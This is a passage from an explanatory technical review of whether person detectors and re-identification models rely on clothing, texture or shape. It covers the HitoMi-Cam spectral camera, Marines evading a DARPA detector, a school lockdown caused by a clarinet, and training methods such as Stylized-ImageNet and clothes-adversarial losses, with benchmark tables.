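Ono trained the network on measurements from 84 garments and 35 background materials. The finished camera detected 71 of the same 84 garments when he photographed them outdoors. He then compared it with several CNN detectors on three sets of pictures. One set showed people in public places, mostly standing, and another showed Ono himself in rapidly changing postures. For the third, he simulated rescue scenes by laying clothes, some of them wet, on the ground among plants and blue tarpaulins and photographing them from above.

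A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped sufficiently with the true one:

overlap = area that both boxes share / total area that the two boxes cover

Ono set the threshold at 0.2, lower than the usual 0.5, because a box around clothes is smaller than a box around a whole person. The table shows average precision. The YOLOv5 detectors differ mainly in size, from "n", the smallest, to "x", the largest.

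| Detector | Public places | Simulated rescue | Changing postures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HitoMi-Cam | 34.0% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| MobileNet-V1 | 68.8% | 40.9% | 45.9% |
| EfficientDet-L0 | 78.0% | 37.0% | 73.3% |
| YOLOv5n | 86.4% | 50.6% | 76.2% |
| YOLOv5l | 96.8% | 53.8% | 97.0% |
| YOLOv5x | 97.8% | 53.6% | 97.6% |

HitoMi-Cam performed far better than the other detectors in the rescue scenes and far worse in public places. There it missed clothes whose spectrum resembled the background, often drew a box around only the top or the trousers, and in one case merged five people into a single detection. It is a working version of the idealised network that uses only clothing, so it would also mistake the clothes on display in a shop for people, as Ono acknowledges.

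In the rescue test, YOLOv5x mostly labelled the smaller target "dog" and only sporadically labelled the larger one "person", even though both were filled with clothes. Fabric alone was evidently not a reliable sign of a person for this detector, which at first seems to contradict the view that detectors depend on clothing. Ono attributes the failures to the detector's dependence on human shape.

But nobody was wearing the clothes. A detector that reports no person in a heap of garments is right, even if "dog" is wrong. Ono describes the low scores as an expected outcome of the task, not a failure of the models. A real casualty might also show a face, hair, hands or shoes, which were absent from the clothes, so the test cannot show whether the cue YOLOv5x lacked was the overall outline of a body or these smaller parts.

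The pictures of Ono in changing postures are better evidence about shape, since a person was wearing the clothes. The two largest detectors in the table scored 97 per cent or more on these pictures, slightly above HitoMi-Cam, so unusual posture alone did little to lower their scores. Smaller detectors did much worse. Viewing angle, lighting and background also differed between these pictures and the rescue scenes, so the empty clothes may not be the only reason for the drop to 54 per cent.

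The comparison favoured HitoMi-Cam in some ways. It received the near-infrared band, while the other detectors had only a colour picture made from the three visible bands. In the rescue scenes, the true boxes enclosed only the clothes, which are what HitoMi-Cam detects. Ono also reports results for a single model that he chose from 42 training attempts, so a typical attempt might do worse. He presents the camera as a supplement to ordinary detectors, and the results support that modest claim. Detection by material and detection by shape fail under different conditions, and a rescue team could use either signal to decide where to look.

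### The Marines whom a detector missed

In a well-known military test, Marines evaded an AI detection system mainly through posture and concealment. Paul Scharre recounts the test in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises his account. DARPA, the US military's research agency, was developing the system to warn a squad when people approached. Marines walked around in front of it for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day, eight of them tried to reach and touch the robot carrying it, and the system detected none of them.

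Phil Root, a DARPA official, told Scharre how Marines evaded a system meant to detect people. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two others approached under a cardboard box, and another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him. Scharre attributes the failures to distributional shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it later receives.

His explanation works best for the somersaults. A somersaulting Marine is still in view, clothes included, but his head, arms and legs are not where they would be if he were walking. If the two Marines wore the same uniforms as when they walked, which seems likely, clothing cannot explain why the detector missed them, and it must have depended on posture, movement or the arrangement of the body. The training data lacked pictures of people in other positions. This fits Root's own comment that a tank looks like a tank even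 when it moves, while a walking person looks different from a standing one.

Concealment better explains the cardboard box and the fir tree. A box over two people hides their outline, faces and clothes, so a camera may have no picture of a person to recognise. A human guard would probably have become suspicious of a moving box with giggling coming from inside, but from knowing how boxes normally behave rather than from a better sense of human shape. More pictures of walking Marines would not have helped, though pictures of moving boxes might have, at least until the Marines chose another object.

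The story is weak evidence about detectors in general. It comes from an official's recollection, with no images, scores or description of the sensors, and the article does not explain how three of the eight Marines approached. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. Still, the story shows how a model can appear to recognise people when it has learned only one way they move.

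### A clarinet and a military costume

On 9 December 2025, a middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after an AI system flagged a student's clarinet as a gun. This was a false alarm about an object, whereas the errors in the road tests were failures to detect a person.

The school used ZeroEyes, which scans security camera video for weapons. When the software flags a possible gun, a company employee reviews the image before an alert goes out. According to The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025), the alert described a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon held like a shouldered rifle. Police arrived within minutes. An officer searched classrooms before dispatchers told him that, on closer review, the weapon might be a band instrument. The officer found the student in the band room, dressed as a military character from a Christmas film for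 a themed dress-up day. WKMG News 6's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* adds, citing the police report, that the student was also wearing a tactical vest.

The clarinet's shape and the student's posture best explain the alert. A clarinet is a long, dark tube, and he held it like a rifle. ZeroEyes searches for weapons, not soldiers, and neither news report contains evidence that the software responded to the uniform. The uniform could have contributed if many of the software's training pictures of rifles showed people in military dress, because camouflage would then have become a shortcut feature for "gun". Testing this would require images of the same student in the same pose in everyday clothes, and in costume with the clarinet in its normal playing position.

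Clothing may have influenced the human reviewer more than the software. An employee who sees a blurred object in the hands of someone in camouflage and a tactical vest has good reason to fear that it is a weapon. The alert also described the middle-school student as a man. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told The Washington Post that reviewers will err on the side of seeing a weapon when a computer reports one and seconds may count. Human review was not a fully independent check, because the reviewer saw the same misleading combination of pose and dress as the software and already knew that the software had flagged it.

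Accounts differ on whether anything went wrong. Sam Alaimo, a co-founder of ZeroEyes, denied that the company had made an error and argued that sending police was better than not sending them. The school superintendent wrote to a parent that the safety system had worked as intended. The message to families mentioned an instrument held like a weapon but not the costume, so the parent complained to WKMG News 6 that the public was judging the system without an important fact. An automated classification in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1312* lists the case under a lack of capability or robustness.

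This kind of mistake can also happen without a costume. In October 2025, another company's system in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and police handcuffed a high-school student. In 2023, ZeroEyes also caused a lockdown in Clute, Texas, by falsely reporting a rifle. ZeroEyes says it has detected more than 1,000 weapons in three years, but without a count of false alarms over the same period, it is impossible to tell how often its alerts are wrong.

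### Costumes and self-driving cars

Halloween is a natural test of how self-driving cars handle unusual clothing, but the public evidence is mainly company statements. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015) quotes a monthly report from Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo. Google had asked children to stand around its parked cars to give the sensors and software practice. Google said the cars drove more cautiously when they detected children, "costumed or not".

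The caution Google described applies only after the car detects a child, so it would not help if a costume prevented detection. Google also reported no accidents for October 2015, which included Halloween, but this is not evidence that its 48 cars detected every costumed person they met, because the number they met is unknown.

Waymo wrote in 2019 that its cars need to recognise pedestrians even when dressed as witches or eight-armed spiders. It said it was using machine learning and experience from 10 million miles on public roads to teach the cars people's "many appearances".

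The extra caution that Waymo described for unfamiliar sights can protect people whom a detector does not recognise. A car that treats an inflatable dinosaur as an unknown object and gives it plenty of room may be as safe as one that labels it "person". In the IIHS tests, the Honda and the Mazda evidently did not slow for the dummy with strips, either as a person or as an unknown object. But a car may predict the movements of an unknown object less well than those of a pedestrian, so the correct label remains useful.

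Neither statement gives a miss rate or compares costumed pedestrians with others, so no failure is documented. If one occurred, its cause would probably depend on the costume. A witch's robe hides the legs but leaves the face and hands visible. An inflatable dinosaur hides almost every sign of a person and is also rare in ordinary traffic, so concealment and missing training data would both be likely causes. An unusual print is a less likely cause, because random printed patterns hid a simulated person from detectors in only about 0.5 to 6 per cent of cases, although patterns optimised to do so usually succeeded.

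## Training changes meant to reduce reliance on texture and clothing

Researchers can test an explanation for a model's reliance on a cue by changing one part of its training and measuring the model again. If a network stops relying on texture after training on images with misleading textures, the original images must have contributed to its preference. To reduce reliance on clothing, researchers have changed the training objective, the choice of photographs for each training step and the extra information supplied with them. Most of these changes raise the scores they target, but not always for the reason their designers intended.

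### Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The outlines mostly survive, but the painting's brushstrokes and colours replace the textures of fur, metal or cloth, so surface pattern no longer predicts the label. The researchers used a different style-transfer technique for their cue-conflict images, because a network might otherwise have scored well on those images merely from having trained on the same technique.

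Training on the repainted images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22 to 81 per cent. The architecture and labels stayed the same, so the original training photographs must have caused much of the bias toward texture. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent, probably partly because the network lost a useful cue and partly because it had never been trained on ordinary photographs.

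A network can classify some of the repainted images without using global shape. After training on the same kind of image, a BagNet limited to 33-pixel patches reached 48.9 per cent top-5 accuracy on them, compared with 79.0 per cent for ResNet-50. Small pieces of contour evidently still helped to identify the object. This may be why Doshi and colleagues found that training on style-transferred images raised shape bias without making networks much better at using the arrangement of parts.

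Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on both versions of ImageNet, and gave one of these networks a final round of training on photographs alone. They then built an object detector from each network and tested the detectors on Pascal VOC, a collection with 20 kinds of object, including people.

| Training images for ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Pascal VOC average precision |
|---|---|---|
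| Photographs | 76.1% | 70.7% |
| Repainted images | 60.2% | 70.6% |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| Both, then photographs alone | 76.7% | 75.1% |

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that shape helps detection because the boxes around objects follow their outlines. But the network with the 81 per cent shape bias, trained only on repainted images, was no better for detection than the ordinary one. Its weaker performance on real photographs may have cancelled out a benefit from shape. The mixed training may instead have helped simply because its images were more varied.

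### Cropping, blur and colour changes

Changing how training images are cropped can also shift the preference from texture toward shape. Random cropping can cut off an object's outline. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* compared random and central crops in training four CNNs, including ResNet-50 and VGG-16. The networks trained on central crops had a higher shape bias throughout training. Increasing the minimum size of random crops also reduced the preference for texture.

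Distorting colours and adding blur or noise also reduced reliance on texture, and the effects added up. A ResNet-50 trained with all three and with less severe cropping had a shape bias of 55.2 per cent, which rose to 62.2 per cent when training lasted three times as long. It learned from ordinary photographs, so a network can favour shape in this test without having seen images with false textures. As with other shape-bias scores, part of the rise could come from the network recognising texture less well.

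### Training on both cues

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training*, kept the altered images the same and changed only their labels. They blended pairs of training photographs, for example to give a chimpanzee the texture of a lemon. The label for each blend was a weighted mixture:

label = γ × (label of the shape) + (1 − γ) × (label of the texture)

With γ = 1 the correct answer is "chimpanzee", and with γ = 0 it is "lemon". Li and colleagues used γ = 0.8 for their main method, so the target was 80 per cent chimpanzee and 20 per cent lemon. All versions of the network also trained on the original photographs.

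Labelling the blends by shape alone did not improve ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-50 scored 76.2 per cent with these labels, against 76.4 per cent with ordinary training. The mixed labels raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 76.9 per cent. The gain was larger for ResNet-152, which went from 78.6 per cent with ordinary training to 79.8 per cent with mixed labels. Doubling the length of ordinary training raised ResNet-152 only to 79.1 per cent.

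One of their examples is a fur coat. A network trained to favour texture labelled it "Egyptian cat", and one trained to favour shape labelled it "poncho". The network trained on both cues labelled it correctly. Fur coats were also among the classes that the shape-favouring network generally recognised poorly, because they are hard to identify from their outline. Texture is good evidence for naming a garment, so a network that discards it makes new mistakes.

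### Whether shape bias makes networks more robust

Geirhos and colleagues found that the network trained on repainted images performed better than the ordinary one on images with noise, low contrast and most other distortions, but not on blurred images. They attributed this advantage to recognising objects by shape. If they are right, any training method that raises shape bias should have a similar benefit.

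*Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (2021) tested this prediction with edge maps, which are drawings of the contours in each photograph. Training networks first on edge maps raised their shape bias, as training on stylised images did, but only the stylised images consistently made them more robust. The paper suggests that the higher shape bias is a by-product, and that repainting improves robustness because it acts as data augmentation, the practice of varying training images so that a network learns to tolerate changes.

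Li and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 fit this explanation. On a standard set of corrupted images, the ordinary network had an error score of 75.0, where lower is better. A network trained only on Stylized-ImageNet scored slightly worse, at 77.3, partly because of its low accuracy on clean images. Their own method scored 67.5. Combining two augmentation methods, DeepAugment and AugMix, which do not specifically teach shape, gave a score of 53.6. A high shape bias is therefore not enough to make a network robust to these corruptions, and it is not the most effective way to do so.

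### Learning from event cameras

An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, so the edge of a moving coat produces a strong signal and a plain wall produces none. Patterned fabric also produces a signal when it moves, so the camera reduces texture but does not remove it.

Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, used event recordings to influence a network that works on ordinary photographs. They first trained a ResNet-34, the "teacher", on recordings of ImageNet pictures shown on a monitor. A second ResNet-34, the "student", then saw the photographs themselves. Its training rewarded it for giving the correct label and for matching the probabilities that the teacher gave to the recording of the same picture:

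loss = (1 − α) × (error on the label) + α × T² × (difference from the teacher)

They set α to 0.2 and T, which softens the probabilities, to 3. This gave the label a weight of 0.8 and the teacher a weight of 0.2 × 3² = 1.8.

The student's shape bias was 37.5 per cent, compared with 21.2 per cent for a ResNet-34 without a teacher. Its ImageNet accuracy fell from 73.9 to 69.7 per cent. Kihara and colleagues describe its decisions as similar to those of humans, but unlike people, the student still chose texture more often than shape.

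Kihara and colleagues claim a shift of preference towards shape, not a strict reduction in reliance on texture, citing the finding by Burgert and colleagues that preference in a cue conflict is not the same as reliance. Some of their other tests do bear on reliance. The student kept 93 per cent of its accuracy when colour was removed, while the ordinary network kept 84 per cent, so the student relied less on colour. Shuffling patches of the image reduced the student's accuracy more, which suggests that it relied more on spatial structure. The student also lost a larger share of its accuracy under severe pixelation, which breaks up edges.

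The researchers compared training with event recordings to other ways of training the same architecture, including one that used a teacher trained on edge maps. In the table, accuracy on sketches measures recognition without most of the usual colour and texture. The last column gives average accuracy on 19 other datasets, for which the researchers kept the network fixed and trained only a simple classifier on its output.

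| Training of ResNet-34 | ImageNet photographs | Sketches | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9% | 23.7% | 73.5% |
| Event-camera teacher | 69.7% | 28.1% | 75.1% |
| Edge-map teacher | 71.1% | 27.9% | 73.7% |
| Photographs and Stylized-ImageNet | 72.2% | 30.8% | 72.6% |
| Adversarial training | 66.0% | 21.3% | 71.7% |

The edge-map teacher improved accuracy on sketches almost as much as the event-camera teacher did, but it raised shape bias only to 27.0 per cent. A network can therefore get better at using contours without a large change in which cue it relies on. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on sketches, which is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that the high shape bias it produces does not come with better recognition of shapes.

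When Kihara and colleagues gave both the ordinary network and the student longer and more varied training, the student's advantage on sketches shrank from 4.4 to 2.0 percentage points. They tested only CNNs, and some of the other benefits were weaker or absent in larger networks. Filming a flat monitor also leaves out the depth and natural movement that an event camera would record on a street.

### Penalising features that reveal the outfit

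Random paintings remove the link between texture and label, but researchers cannot repaint clothing so easily without also altering the person. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* therefore leaves the photographs as they are and changes the objective. *Clothes-Changing Person Re-identification with RGB Modality Only* (2022) calls its method clothes-based adversarial loss, or CAL. It requires a label for the outfit in every training image as well as for the person. Training alternates between two steps:

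1. A small classifier learns to name the outfit from the feature vector that the main network produces for each image.
2. The main network then changes its feature vectors so that the classifier can no longer tell which of a person's outfits the image shows.

In the second step, CAL rewards features that fit all of a person's own outfits better than they fit other people's. It cannot reward just any wrong outfit prediction, because each outfit label belongs to one person, so features that reveal nothing about the label would also reveal nothing about the person.

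Suppose Anna has a red and a blue outfit in the training set, and Ben has one outfit. For a picture of Anna in red, let r, b and n measure how well the classifier thinks the features fit Anna's red outfit, Anna's blue outfit and Ben's outfit. With equal weight on Anna's two outfits, the penalty is

loss = −½ log(r / (r + n)) − ½ log(b / (b + n))

If r = 8, b = 1 and n = 1, the features clearly reveal the red outfit and the loss is about 0.41. If r and b are both 4.5 and n is still 1, the loss falls to about 0.20. The features still identify Anna, but no longer show what she is wearing. (The general formula appears in Han, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *See What You Seek*, who describe the competing outfits as the same person's. The loss can keep people apart only if they are other people's, as in this example.)

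CAL reached rank-1 accuracy of 40.1 per cent on LTCC and 55.2 per cent on PRCC when people changed clothes. The ResNet-50 that Qian and colleagues trained in 2020 scored 20.1 per cent on LTCC, though other differences in training may explain part of that gap. CAL's penalty removes only the clothing information that its own classifier can detect, so a more powerful classifier might still recover the outfit from the same features.

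### Adding body shape or text

Other methods give the network information about the body, such as a silhouette, joint positions or a three-dimensional model. *Coarse Attribute Prediction with Task Agnostic Distillation* (Pathak and Rawat, 2025) lists several of these, with scores between 40.9 and 46.2 per cent on LTCC and between 56.5 and 61.8 per cent on PRCC. Most did better than CAL. But CCFA, which uses no such information, reached 45.3 per cent on LTCC and 61.2 per cent on PRCC, so scores in this range don't require explicit information about the body.

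Pathak and Rawat argue that silhouettes and joint positions are unreliable in blurred or pixelated pictures. They tested two additions to a model that includes CAL. The first trained the model to predict a person's gender and to separate identity from pose. The second trained it to produce similar features for sharp and artificially degraded versions of the same picture.

| Model | LTCC, clothes changed | PRCC, clothes changed |
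|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.1% | 58.0% |
| With gender and pose | 43.4% | 60.2% |
| With degraded pictures | 43.4% | 61.2% |
| With both | 46.4% | 64.0% |

Training on degraded pictures does not specifically target clothing, but it helped at least as much as gender and pose did. Some of the failures after a change of clothes must therefore come from poor image quality. The model might have recognised the same person in the same new outfit if it had a sharper view of the face or build.

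Han and colleagues used text to reduce reliance on clothing. Their method starts from CLIP, which can compare pictures with written phrases, and learns two phrases for each person in the training set: "a photo of a … person" and "a photo of the … clothes". Training fills the gaps with strings of numbers that work like words. The researchers then tried to remove the clothing phrase from the person phrase, and used the result to guide the image network. The best version scored 45.9 per cent on LTCC and 62.8 per cent on PRCC, compared with 41.6 and 60.9 per cent for the same network without the two additions.

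The removal step may not work as Han and colleagues describe. Let p be the vector for the person phrase and c the vector for the clothing phrase. The published formula is

result = p − (c · p / ‖p‖²) p

Everything on the right is a multiple of p, so the result points along the same line as p and contains the same share of clothing information. Removing that information would require subtracting the part of p that lies along c. The method also has a separate loss that pushes the two phrases apart, which could account for the improvement.

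### The highest scores of 2026

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Instance-Adaptive Low-Rank Orthogonal Subspaces for Clothes-Changing Person Re-Identification*, train an image network to encode less information about clothing. They had GPT-4o describe the clothes in the training pictures, converted the descriptions to vectors, and found the 16 main directions along which those vectors vary. Another network adapts these directions to each picture. Training adds a penalty equal to the squared cosine between the image network's feature vector and the part of that vector that lies along the adapted directions.

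In the earlier two-number example, Anna in a red jacket had the vector (3, 1), where the first number is jacket colour and the second is build. The clothing part of this vector is (3, 0), and the squared cosine between the two is 9/10 = 0.9. For the vector (1, 3), it would be 0.1. Training lowers this value, which shrinks the contribution of jacket colour relative to build.

This model scored 74.4 per cent on PRCC and 56.1 per cent on LTCC. Without the clothing penalty it scored 70.6 and 52.2 per cent, so the penalty added just under four points on each. Most of the advantage over CAL came from other parts of the system, including a much larger image encoder pretrained with captions and a training objective that gives all pictures of the same person similar representations.

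*MINER* (Nir, Strugo and Shamir, 2026) changes how training pictures are selected. The program picks one person at random and then favours others who look similar. For each person, it prefers two outfits that look as different as possible, seen by different cameras. A training step is therefore more likely to include, for example, Anna in a red jacket, Anna in a blue jacket and Ben in a red jacket, so that a model is penalised if it matches people by jacket. The preference for similar people is mild, with the most similar person at most about seven times as likely to be chosen as the least similar. Always taking the hardest cases lowered rank-1 accuracy on PRCC by 3.7 percentage points.

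Nir and colleagues tested the two preferences separately on PRCC. Choosing people and outfits at random gave 67.1 per cent. Favouring similar people raised this to 72.0 per cent, favouring different outfits raised it only to 67.5 per cent, and doing both raised it to 73.6 per cent. PRCC has only two outfits per person, so there was little choice of outfits. The gain on this dataset came mainly from training the model to tell similar people apart.

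The table shows rank-1 accuracy when people have changed clothes. DIFFER, a 2025 method by Liang and Rawat, also uses text descriptions to separate clothing from identity.

| Method | PRCC | LTCC |
|---|---|---|
| CAL (2022) | 55.2% | 40.1% |
| Han and colleagues | 62.8% | 45.9% |
| Pathak and Rawat | 64.0% | 46.4% |
| DIFFER (2025) | 68.5% | 58.2% |
| Kim and Kim | 74.4% | 56.1% |
| Nir and colleagues, starting from a general image encoder | 74.5% | 60.2% |
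| Nir and colleagues, starting from DIFFER | 73.9% | 60.9% |

On PRCC, the two best results are practically equal, and Nir and colleagues list HPL, a 2025 method based on the much smaller ResNet-50, at 74.3 per cent. The lead on LTCC is larger but less certain. Kim and Kim point out that DIFFER's starting model already scored 54.6 per cent there, while similar models in other papers scored about 45 per cent. They suspect a difference in implementation, which could also have raised Nir and colleagues' scores, because their experiments were built on DIFFER's code.

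Whether a paper can claim the best result also depends on which methods it includes in its comparison. *QA-ReID* (2026) reports a clothes-changing score of 42.9 per cent on LTCC, the highest in its comparison but well below several results from 2025.

A model that reasons in words has not yet done as well. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Matching*, trained a vision-language model to compare two pictures, write down its reasons and decide whether they show the same person. It scored 46.4 per cent on PRCC. The reasoning model judges only the five most similar pictures, which an ordinary retrieval model selects first. If the retrieval model relies on clothing and leaves out the right person, the reasoning model cannot correct the mistake.

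### What the models use instead of clothing

A higher score on images of people who have changed clothes does not prove that a model recognises bodies. Han and colleagues mapped their model's responses to images and found that they were strongest at the head, shoulders, lower body and shoes. They note that people often keep the same shoes when they change their other clothes, so the model may have come to rely on shoes instead of other clothing. It also responded strongly to knees, which Han and colleagues acknowledge could cause problems when someone wears long trousers.

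A model trained to ignore clothing may rely on hair instead. *MSP-ReID* (2026) aims to make matching robust to changes in both, and scored about ten points above CAL on PRCC. But Han and colleagues count hair, glasses and backpacks among the stable features that a model should use. Whether one of these features is a shortcut depends on the time between pictures. A backpack is useful for following someone through a station, but much less useful for recognizing them a month later.

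On PRCC, the best version of Nir and colleagues' model matched people correctly in 100 per cent of searches when their clothes stayed the same and in about 74 per cent when they changed. This gap suggests that the model still relies on clothing, but the pictures with different clothes were also taken on a different day, which may explain part of the gap.

### The cost of ignoring clothes

A model that ignores clothing gives up a useful cue, so it should do worse when people don't change clothes. Han and colleagues compared methods on Market-1501, the dataset in which each person wears only one outfit. The five ordinary re-identification methods scored between 95.1 and 96.5 per cent. CAL scored 85.0 per cent in their reproduction, and AIM, another method designed to remove clothing bias, scored 70.3 per cent.

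These figures probably exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by discouraging the use of clothing. If CAL was trained on Market-1501, each person had only one outfit, so the penalty had no second outfit to make indistinguishable from the first. In that case, the low score may have more to do with how Han and colleagues set up the training than with the loss of clothing information. Their own method, which includes the same penalty, scored 95.2 per cent.

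On LTCC's general test, which mixes changed and unchanged clothes, their two additions raised accuracy from 79.5 to 79.9 per cent with the larger network and from 73.0 to 75.7 per cent with ResNet-50. Improving recognition after a change of clothes therefore does not have to reduce accuracy on other searches. One reason may be that these methods reduce the weight given to clothing without eliminating it.

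Both CAL and the method of Nir and colleagues need outfit labels, and the second also needs at least two outfits per person. Ordinary surveillance footage from a single day provides neither. Nir and colleagues acknowledge that their method is weaker on LTCC because some people in that dataset have only one outfit.

### Detecting people in unusual attire

None of the experiments described here tested whether a remedy helps a detector find people in costumes, robes or reflective workwear. The closest result is the improvement on Pascal VOC, but that is an average over all object classes, most of which are not people, and Geirhos and colleagues did not group the people by clothing. The clothes-changing methods do not test detection either, because they start from pictures in which a person has already been found.

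The remedies could also work better for some outfits than others. A detector that relied more on outlines might be better at detecting people in close-fitting clothes with an unfamiliar print, but an inflatable costume hides the outline too. Penalising features that reveal the outfit could make a detector worse, because the transition from a collar to a neck is good evidence that a person is there.

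A direct test would train two detectors that differ only in the remedy, and compare them on the same people in ordinary and in unusual clothes. The relevant measure is the extra improvement for unusual clothes:

effect of the remedy on attire = (gain for unusual clothes) − (gain for ordinary clothes)

If stylised training raised detection from 90 to 93 per cent for people in ordinary clothes and from 60 to 63 per cent for people in unusual ones, the gap would stay at 30 percentage points. The detector would be better in general, but as dependent on familiar dress as before. If detection in unusual clothes rose to 75 per cent instead, the gap would shrink by 12 percentage points.
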